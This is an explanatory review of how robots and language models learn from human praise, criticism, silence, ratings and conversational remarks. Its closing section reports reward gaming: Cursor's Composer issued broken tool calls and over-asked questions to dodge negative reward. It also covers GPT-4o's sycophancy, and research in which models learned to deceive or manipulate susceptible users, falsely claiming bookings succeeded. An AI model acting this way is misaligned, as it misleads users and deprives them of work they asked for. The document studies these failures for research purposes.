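Loftin and colleagues found hardly any trainers who mainly criticised. They had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats, which appeared from 12 places around the screen. The dog ran to one of four sides, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted training sessions by whether the trainer responded to right actions more than half the time, and whether the trainer did the same for wrong actions.

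| Trainer's habit | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Usually responds to both right and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
| Usually praises right actions, ignores wrong ones | 125 | 59 |
| Usually criticises wrong actions, ignores right ones | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely responds to either | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers included people from dog-training groups, and many dog trainers prefer to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to train this way. That probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Among both volunteers and paid workers, though, people who mainly praised far outnumbered people who mainly criticised. When a trainer's silence meant something in these sessions, it usually meant that the dog had made a mistake.

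The learner's appearance made little difference. Some of the paid workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, and Loftin and colleagues found no significant differences in their feedback habits. When the dog cried out after punishment, 24% of sessions mainly used praise, compared with 10–14% in the ordinary versions, but this difference was not significant either. Loftin and colleagues still concluded that the cry influenced people, which these results don't support.

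The meaning of silence can also change during training. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same habit in both halves of about 85% of sessions. The most common change, in about 7% of sessions, was from mainly praising to responding to both right and wrong actions. One participant ignored mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, and punished them once it knew better. Another began to reward correct actions only now and then as the dog improved, so silence no longer meant that an action was wrong. The model assumes fixed habits, so it can't represent either change directly.

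The results of the Pac-Man study by Cederborg and colleagues seem to show the opposite. The volunteers were silent for 30% of the moves they judged, and the learner did better when the software treated silence as "good". This was true even with volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may tend to use silence for approval, but they also give a simpler explanation, which is that the moves in the recorded games were better than random ones. If 80% of the moves were good and people gave no feedback on a random subset, about 80% of that subset would be good too. Counting those moves as good would then help even though the silence carried no information. A beginner makes far more mistakes, so the same rule could reinforce many of them.

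### Does it speed up learning?

Loftin and colleagues tested their algorithms with the volunteers who trained the virtual dog. In the first study, they compared a Bayesian learner with two learners that treated presses as numbers and chose the action with the highest average. The Bayesian learner eventually got all 12 responses right in 53% of sessions. The numerical learner that skipped silent steps did so in 17%, and the one that counted silence as 0 did so in 19%.

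This result does not show that silence is useful, because the Bayesian learner in this study ignored silence too, since it assumed that trainers withheld praise and criticism equally. It also counted only the last press after each action, so people could correct a slip, whereas the other two learners added up all the presses.

The second study tested this directly by comparing that Bayesian learner with the version that infers what silence means. The version that learned from silence got everything right in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the one that ignored it. The two reached 50% and 75% accuracy about equally fast. The advantage appeared later, which makes sense because the algorithm needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what a trainer's silence means.

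Only 26 people completed training in this study, and most sessions came from people who mainly praised. Silence from such trainers is informative, so these conditions were favourable. Loftin and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with different kinds of trainer. An agent in a 15-by-15 grid had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps the agent needed.

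| Simulated trainer | Infers the meaning of silence | Ignores silence | Assumes silence means "wrong" | Assumes silence means "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to nearly everything | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mainly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mainly criticises | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Misreading silence did much more harm than ignoring it. Inferring what silence meant from the trainer's behaviour had little downside in any condition, and at least halved the learning time when the trainer mainly used one button. These simulated trainers followed the model exactly and never changed their habits, so the figures show what is possible under ideal conditions.

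In the simulations, the learner that inferred the meaning of silence needed about 15 presses from the trainer who mainly criticised, but 54 from the one who mainly praised. As an agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so a trainer who criticises has less to do and one who praises has more. A trainer with their own work might therefore prefer to press only when something goes wrong, provided the agent knows they are doing this.

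### When doing nothing is a decision

Silence is easier to interpret when the trainer has a strong reason to act. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) studied an expert supervising a self-driving car. The expert lets the car drive, takes over when it is about to leave the track, and returns control once it is safe.

Spencer and colleagues' algorithm learns from all parts of this process:

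1. While the expert does nothing, it treats the car's actions as good enough.
2. When the expert takes over, it treats the situation just before as bad.
3. While the expert is steering, it treats their actions as a demonstration of how to recover.

The algorithm turns these judgements into limits on the car's estimated action values. Actions the expert tolerated should have values on the good side of a threshold, and those that led to a takeover should have values on the bad side. The car then drives with the updated estimates, and the process repeats. In tests with a simulated car and a real one, the car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control (about one minute of driving).

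An intervention gives the learner more information than a "bad" press, because it also shows what to do instead. The lack of an intervention gives less than a "good" press, because it shows only that the car's driving was acceptable, not whether it could have been better. Once the expert no longer needs to take over, the car gets no feedback that would lead it to improve, much like the rat whose trainer keeps praising it for approaching the chain.

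The method also assumes that the expert is watching. Someone in charge of a fast car has a strong reason to pay attention and act in time. A person who walks past the robot in the aisle without pressing anything may be satisfied with it or thinking about something else.

### Why the balance of praise differs between studies

Praise clearly outnumbered criticism in the kitchen game, but the two were almost exactly equal in number when Ho and colleagues had people judge every possible move of a virtual dog once.

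Part of the difference comes from what the learner does. Ho and colleagues chose the moves, so bad ones appeared in a fixed proportion. When a learner acts on its own, the trainer's feedback influences which actions it repeats and which it drops. As it improves, people have more to praise. But this can't explain why people favoured praise even at the start of the kitchen game, or when they watched recordings in which half the attempts failed.

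The freedom to stay silent may explain more. Ho and colleagues required a response to every move, although "doing nothing" was one of the options on the scale. In the kitchen, people could let a mistake pass, as many of Loftin's trainers did. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its trainer praises 90% of its correct actions but criticises only 40% of its mistakes. Then 69% of the feedback is positive, close to the figure in the kitchen, although the trainer has never praised a mistake. If the same trainer had to say "good" or "bad" every time, half the feedback would be positive.

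A surplus of praise can come from at least two habits. If people praise poor actions out of kindness, some of the praise is wrong and the learner should trust it less. If they let mistakes pass in silence, the praise is accurate, but silence may mean that an action was wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these habits from the overall share of positive feedback. They have to record how people respond to right and wrong actions separately, as Loftin and colleagues did.

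### Can an agent learn from praise alone?

Suppose the robot in the aisle always steps right because earlier praise has given it a Δ of 20. The person now wants it on the left but can only press "good". If the robot ignores silence, it never learns this, because it never tries the left and so gives the person nothing to praise.

Suppose the robot knows that this person misjudges 10% of its steps and withholds praise from only 10% of the steps they think are right. Since they can't criticise, they are silent after every step they think is wrong. Each silence is then about 0.7 times as strong as a "bad" as evidence against a step. Cancelling the earlier praise takes about 28 silent meetings, compared with 20 presses of "bad", so the negative button saves an attentive trainer only a little time.

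But if the person had stopped pressing because they were satisfied, the same 28 silences would have made the robot begin to doubt a habit that they liked. A "bad" button lets the robot tell the two cases apart, because a dissatisfied person can press it while a satisfied person stays silent.

Praise alone can therefore be enough if the trainer reliably praises correct actions, the agent treats silence as a sign of a mistake, and the agent tries enough alternatives to find a correct one. Mistakes must also do little harm, because the agent can't learn from silence to avoid a dangerous action until it has taken it. Suhr and Artzi's agent met few of these conditions, and it learned more slowly when the software discarded leaders' criticism without replacing it.

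A person who works on a task with a robot is unlikely to praise every correct action, so their silence is hard to interpret and their criticism becomes more important. But much of that criticism may follow the person's own mistakes. If so, a robot that reverses its last action after every "bad" would often undo a correct one. It should first check whether the person had just made a wrong move.

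## Buttons, scales, prompts and timing: how the interface shapes the signal

People who could stay silent about a mistake gave mostly praise, while people who had to rate every move gave about as much criticism as praise. Some of what looks like a trainer's habit may therefore come from the interface, which the designer chooses. A trainer might have two buttons or a scale from 0 to 10, and might respond at any time or only when the robot asks. If the robot can learn from what the trainer says, the trainer might not need buttons.

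### Two buttons or a scale?

If a person can only press "good" or "bad", a slight detour and a collision both get a "bad". A scale lets the person show the difference, but most systems have used buttons because researchers believed that people use numbers inconsistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*.

Researchers showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half of the workers rated each movement as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100, so each worker rated every movement twice. The researchers didn't mention the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice it.

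| Type of rating | What counts as agreement | How often people agreed with themselves | Agreement expected from random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same button | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as button presses if the learner ignores small differences. A margin of 2 points doesn't give the scale an unfair advantage, even though it can cover five of the eleven possible scores, because someone who rated at random would still agree with themselves less often within that margin than with two buttons.

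Ratings drifted in both groups. Although the clips were identical, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating by more than about 10% in the second half, with 48 becoming more generous and 26 harsher. Ji and Chen had suggested that trainers shift their standards as an agent improves, but the robot in these clips didn't improve. Some drift therefore happens whatever the learner does, and an agent that treats every change in feedback as evidence about its progress will sometimes be wrong.

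The drift was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who used buttons. This difference may only mean that small changes are easier to detect on a finer scale. Both kinds of rating took about half an hour for all 200 clips. They also matched, about equally well, the quantities that TAMER, policy shaping and COACH try to learn.

However, people may not use the whole scale. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that some put only one piece of behaviour into certain rating classes.

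### When a 6 is praise and when it is criticism

A score of 6 may be praise from a strict trainer and criticism from a generous one. Yu and colleagues wrote an algorithm, STEADY, that works out the difference from each person's own scores:

1. It splits the first 20 scores at their average, putting those above it in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the two groups further apart.
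3. It gives the score more weight if it lies far from the opposite group, and less if it lies between the two.

Suppose a strict trainer has so far given positive scores of 7, 8 and 9 and negative scores of 2, 3 and 4. A new score of 6 is placed in whichever group leaves the two group averages further apart. The averages are 4.5 apart if the 6 joins the positive group and 4.25 apart if it joins the negative group, so it counts as praise. A generous trainer might have positive scores of 9, 10 and 10 and negative scores of 6, 7 and 7. The averages are then 2.1 apart if the 6 joins the positive group and 3.2 apart if it joins the negative group, so it counts as criticism.

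To test STEADY, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's ratings and ran it ten times on the real robot. The total reward for a run could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on STEADY's output scored on average 4.2 points higher than agents trained on button presses and 5.1 points higher than agents trained on the raw scores minus 5, so the scale had no advantage over the buttons without STEADY's processing.

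Two simpler conversions also did worse than STEADY. One counted every score above 5 as praise. The other compared each score with the average of the latest 20, and was 6.1 points behind. During a series of good moves, a running average marks the slightly less good ones as bad.

These agents learned from recordings, so nobody adjusted their scores in response to what an agent had learned. The task was also deliberately simple. The result supports using scales with trainers who give many ratings, but it doesn't show how STEADY performs when the robot and the person are both changing.

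### Asking about progress instead of quality

The wording of the question matters too. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people five recordings of a robot making tea. One group of 18 rated the quality of the robot's behaviour from 0 to 100, and another 18 rated how much of the task was complete. The table gives the average ratings at the end of each recording.

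| What happened | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| It failed to pick up the stirrer and carried on without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| It failed to pick up the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| It dropped the cup at the beginning | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last row, people who rated quality gave the robot 91 even though it had failed, presumably because its final movements looked fine. Those who rated progress gave it 23. Progress ratings also varied less from person to person, with an average standard deviation of 15.6, compared with 28.3 for quality ratings. In a separate test with 40 people, rating progress took no more effort than rating quality.

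Progress ratings could also help prevent positive reward cycles. Ideally, a progress rating depends only on the current situation, not the route to it, like the potentials in reward shaping. If a robot took the *change* in progress as its reward, the rewards around a loop back to its starting point would add up to zero. However, progress ratings can obscure careless work, since the dropped cup lowered the rating by only 2.5 points. In a shared task, the rating also measures the pair's progress without showing who achieved it.

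### Should the robot ask for feedback?

The raters in these studies had no other work to do. Coroiu and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center reviewed earlier research and reported an experiment with people who did.

The review screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 about robots that learn from human feedback and kept the 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. Ten of these studies had fewer than 25 participants. Eight of the 20 measured how much feedback people gave, but only two checked whether it was correct and only one examined its timing.

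The experiment compared feedback that people volunteer with feedback that a system requests. Participants sorted crates by colour in a virtual-reality workshop for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The 23 people in the volunteer group opened the question by pressing a button on their controller. For the other 21, it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

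Prompted workers gave 9.2 responses on average, and volunteers gave 5.2. The prompts had no credible effect on mental workload or on the time people spent on each response, though the workload estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The gap in responses may be larger than reported because the researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. If all four were volunteers, which seems likely, including them would lower that group's average to about 4.5.

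Prompting produced more answers but apparently fewer complaints. Positive responses made up 93% of prompted feedback and 78% of volunteered feedback. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs-down per prompted worker and 1.2 per volunteer.

Volunteered feedback was also a better guide to how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. A one-unit rise on the study's normalised safety scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 among volunteers, but by only 1.1 among prompted workers. The difference is credible but imprecise, and could be anywhere from slight to nearly sevenfold. Prompted workers also gave so few negative answers that there was little variation for their sense of safety to explain.

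Coroiu and colleagues suggest that volunteered feedback was also more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates don't support this. They measured danger by how close the robot came to a collision in the five seconds before each response. The gap between the groups was not clearly different from zero, and if anything, near-collisions lowered prompted workers' ratings more.

They point out two features of the experiment that could have made prompted answers more positive. The prompt appeared right after the robot had successfully completed a delivery. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always "sufficient" in a literal sense, even when it felt uncomfortable. A prompt a few seconds after a close pass might have produced very different answers.

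The robot followed a fixed navigation program and didn't learn from the responses, so the experiment shows what people express under each arrangement, but not which arrangement would produce a better robot. It does suggest a problem for the learning rules. A worker who would otherwise have stayed silent has to choose a button when prompted, and the learner gives that answer as much weight as a complaint that somebody stopped work to make.

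### Asking only when it might help

A prompt after every third crate appears whether or not the robot needs an answer. In *selective querying*, the agent asks only when it expects the answer to be useful. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) describes a version called SPARQ, in which the agent asks for help if its performance has clearly dropped or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must wait after each question before asking another, and it can ask no more than a fixed number in total.

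They tested it on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube:

| When the robot asked | Successful attempts | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalled or reversed | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |

Asking selectively halved the number of questions, but so did asking at random. The paper attributes this to the task, which was so simple that help was useful at almost any moment. It still favors SPARQ because SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly, which might tire people less.

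Erskine and colleagues also got mixed results with an agent that asked about the actions it was least sure of. Its questions helped with insulin dosing but made little difference in the taxi game. Choosing when to ask seems to help only if some moments are much more informative than others.

In both projects, a program answered the questions, so nobody had to stop working to reply. In SPARQ, the program supplied the correct action instead of a rating. This lack of human testing is common. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a 2025 review by Muslimani and Taylor, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of preference-learning algorithms with people other than themselves. A robot in the aisle that used SPARQ's rule would start asking questions when it and the person had begun to block each other again, which is when the person would have the least patience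 for them.

### What should the robot show in return?

People can only judge what they understand the robot to be doing. If the robot in the aisle leans left to let someone else past, and the person giving feedback takes this as the start of a step left, their "bad" refers to a step the robot never planned to take.

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how often such misunderstandings occur. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit the legs of a small chair. The robot knew part of the task, and people could stop it at any time and move its arm to the right place. Each person taught it in three ways:

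- With no display, they could only watch the robot move.
- With a monitor, they saw the points the robot planned to reach, in green if it was confident and red if it was unsure.
- With an augmented-reality headset, they saw the same points over the real chair, and a wristband squeezed their wrist when the robot was unsure.

The robot estimated its uncertainty by training several copies of its model from different random starting points and checking whether they disagreed about the next movement.

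Without a display, people misread the robot's goal 35% of the time. For example, one person saw the robot reaching for the leftmost chair leg and "corrected" it by moving it to the rightmost one. With either display, people taught the part of the task the robot was attempting in every trial. The robot then placed the legs more accurately, and did best with the headset.

Even so, participants gave the monitor the highest preference ratings. Several found the headset heavy, although one complained that the monitor made them look away from the robot. The sample is small, and participants taught the robot by moving its arm rather than by pressing "good" or "bad". But misreading the robot should be at least as harmful with buttons, because a button press does not reveal the misunderstanding.

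A display can help people more than they realise. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) found that when a robot showed people what it had learned, they taught it more efficiently and predicted its behaviour better, but didn't report understanding it any better.

In a study by Solomon and colleagues, some of the 280 participants saw the old and new versions of an agent side by side after each update, on the board where they had given feedback. Others saw them on a board chosen to bring out the difference in their scores. When an update had made the agent worse overall, the first group chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the second group did so 72.7% of the time. Yet the first group gave higher ratings when asked whether the display helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer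 who relied on user satisfaction could easily choose the less useful display.

A robot can also explain in words what it is unsure about before it requests a demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature of the task it is unsure about, such as a nearby person or laptop.

### Reading approval from the next remark

Teammates who talk to each other give feedback without needing a button. If someone repeats a request in different words, the first attempt probably failed, and if they move on to the next job, it probably succeeded. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on these signals in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*.

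A person and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person described between three and five of them in typed messages, and the model had to select exactly those shapes within 20 turns. After each round of games, the software took three steps:

1. It showed a language model each remark that followed one of the player's selections, and asked whether the remark was positive or negative. Moving on to the next shape counted as positive.
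2. It trained the player to make the selections that had received positive remarks.
3. It released the new player for the next round.

The language model that interpreted the remarks was the original version of the player. It could recognise disapproval even though the player still failed most of its games, because "try again" means much the same thing in any task. For more than 90% of the remarks it labelled positive, human judges agreed that the speaker was at least not dissatisfied.

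Over six rounds, the success rate rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of people succeeded in every game. In the last round, Chen and colleagues also brought back the first version of the agent. It succeeded in 33% of games, so almost none of the improvement came from people learning to play with the agent. In CerealBar, people's adaptation had accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

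Versions of the player that learned only from positive remarks did better than those that also used negative ones. This appears to contradict the CerealBar result, in which discarding criticism slowed learning. One likely reason for the difference is the number of choices. Ten shapes allow 1,024 different selections, so a "no" rules out only one of about a thousand, while a "yes" identifies a good one. With only two choices, such as the sides of an aisle, a "no" is as informative as a "yes". However, the versions that used criticism also had different learning rules, so the criticism may not be the only reason they did worse.

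Learning from ordinary conversation is harder than learning from a game in which every remark concerns the same ten shapes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They trained models on what users said was wrong as well as on whether users were satisfied. This improved answers to short test questions but not to longer and more complex ones.

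*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a way to use the content of a complaint more precisely. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "yes" and adds a sentence, and the user objects that they wanted one word. The software then calculates how likely each word of the answer would have been if the model had seen the objection first. The learning signal for word i is

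log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where x is the request, o is the objection, and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer up to that word. If "yes" is equally likely either way, its signal is 0 and the model keeps it. If the objection lowers the probability of the next word from 0.6 to 0.03, that word's signal is about −3, and training makes it less likely. The criticism therefore applies only to the part of the answer that caused it, whereas a "bad" button would have counted against the correct "yes" too.

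### Choosing an interface for someone with other work to do

A scale is worth having only if the software can learn how each person uses it. STEADY begins with 20 scores, which would take a worker about an hour to provide at the rate of the volunteers in the crate experiment. That is reasonable for someone who spends all day with one robot, but two buttons make more sense for someone who passes it a few times a day.

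Volunteered feedback contained more complaints and reflected people's sense of safety better, but the robot has to work out what their silence means. A designer could let people volunteer feedback and also prompt them occasionally at random moments. The answers would sample what people think when they say nothing, which Loftin's algorithm has to infer indirectly. Nobody in the crate experiment used this combination, so how much attention it would take is unknown. The designer should avoid prompting people at the end of a successful job, since this may draw out approval they wouldn't otherwise give.

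Spoken remarks keep the person's hands free, and the shape game shows that a model can learn a great deal from them. But the player's partner in that game had to keep talking to get anything done. Two people can pass in an aisle without speaking, and if one blocks the other and someone mutters "not again", they may be talking about themselves.

Displays draw attention away from the work, as the participant who had to look away from the robot noticed. In the aisle, a light on the robot's left or right side would be enough. It would show the person which action they were judging, early enough for them to step the other way and avoid the block.

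## Whether learning from approval teaches the agent to help or to please

Suppose the robot in the aisle plays a cheerful tune whenever it passes someone, and people press "good" more often when they hear it. The robot may learn to play the tune more often without getting better at passing. A small robot has few ways to please people, but a language model can flatter, reassure or mislead them. Companies now retrain such models on their users' reactions, and the results show models learning both to help and to please.

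### A coding assistant that learns when to stay silent

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts and suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions distract programmers from their work. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that on September 12 Cursor released a version trained on programmers' responses.

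Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, because the average reward is positive only above that threshold. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15.

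More generally, if the reward for acceptance is a and the penalty for rejection is b, the threshold is b/(a + b). With no penalty for rejection, the threshold would be 0 and the model would never gain reward by withholding a suggestion. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. This is good evidence that learning from approval can make an agent more useful. But a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, which the acceptance rate would not show.

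### An agent that avoids being judged

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better test than whether someone accepted it, because the programmer has had time to find out if it works.

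AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) found the failures more interesting than the engineering. Cursor's team describes two:

- To read files or run commands, Composer has to issue tool calls in a fixed format. The training software originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because these never earned a negative reward.
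- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits, since code it had not written could not count against it.

The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. Trying earns −0.4 on average and a broken call earns 0, so Composer gets more reward by making a broken call. Tab's silence spares the programmer a poor suggestion, but Composer's broken calls left the programmer without the work they had asked for.

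Cursor's engineers began counting broken calls as negative examples. They also monitored how often Composer edited code, which showed them that it was asking too many questions, and then changed the reward. They argue that gaming is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because users are trying to get work done. This is plausible for code, where mistakes eventually cause visible problems. It is less convincing when users like the behaviour that the designer wants to prevent.

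### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

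One of several changes in the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also concluded that user feedback had probably increased the flattery further, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

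A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w

The honest answer wins as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, although neither reward has changed.

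OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much each change had contributed, so the case does not show that the thumbs data alone caused the flattery. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Before OpenAI released the model, some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If users' ratings favour flattery, a test based on those ratings will favour it too. OpenAI released the model based on these results and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that it will test for flattery before a release and treat behaviour problems as grounds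 for stopping one.

### What a model can learn from susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of learning can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users, using a pool of about 128,000 opening situations.
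2. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". It then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit | To encourage it, including theft and violence |
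| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in these first tests, where every simulated user rewarded it. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible and described those users to the model as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

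A few susceptible users can have this effect if the model can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers anyone else's by 5. Giving harmful replies to everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 5, or about −4.8 points. Giving them only to susceptible users would raise it by 0.06, a tiny gain, but one that doesn't lower anyone else's rating. If the model is unsure whether a user is susceptible, a harmful reply raises the expected rating when the chance exceeds 5/(3 + 5), or 62.5%. Cursor's 25% threshold follows from the same rule.

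The model could identify susceptible users without being told that they were gullible. In one version of the experiment, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use it. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

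Neither remedy they tested was reliable. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model switched from one form of deception to another. It stopped falsely claiming success and learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter had more trouble recognising.

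These experiments show what training can produce from such feedback, but not how often people give it, because the booking tool always failed and no real person took part. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real users, based on more than 500,000 rated conversations with the chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But in conversations where people had evidently acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgement, often with regret, the share was well below average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

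The study also tested a reward model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make risky replies much more or less common, so a broader reward can fail to correct the problem even when it doesn't encourage it.

Training on automated scores raises a similar concern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports on successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions more often followed what they believed their grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted.

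### What companies gain from real users' feedback

Meta has tried to limit the harm by combining approval with other rewards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a reply a heart. They used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million live prompts.

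| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training clearly pleased users, but it is less clear whether it helped them, because hearts were the target and the helpfulness score fell. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart before the training, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

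People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. So when the weight on predicted hearts was highest, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Han and colleagues limited this by lowering the weight. For later work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that charm could not make up for being unhelpful.

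Complaints appear to be more useful than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified user messages in a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% expressed praise, while 26.5% repeated a request with some indication of what had been missing. They had a model use these messages to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and trained the model to prefer the remaining rewrites. The trained model followed instructions and suited individual users better than the comparison models, and human judges broadly agreed. A similar method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, though that training used simulated users to point out mistakes.

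*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also reports gains from real conversations. After one model was trained on 14,000 of them, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and none of its other scores fell. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding questions.

Liu and colleagues found that training a model to repeat answers that users had praised could make it worse. The requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A designer can remove some of the most misleading approval by filtering out these exchanges.

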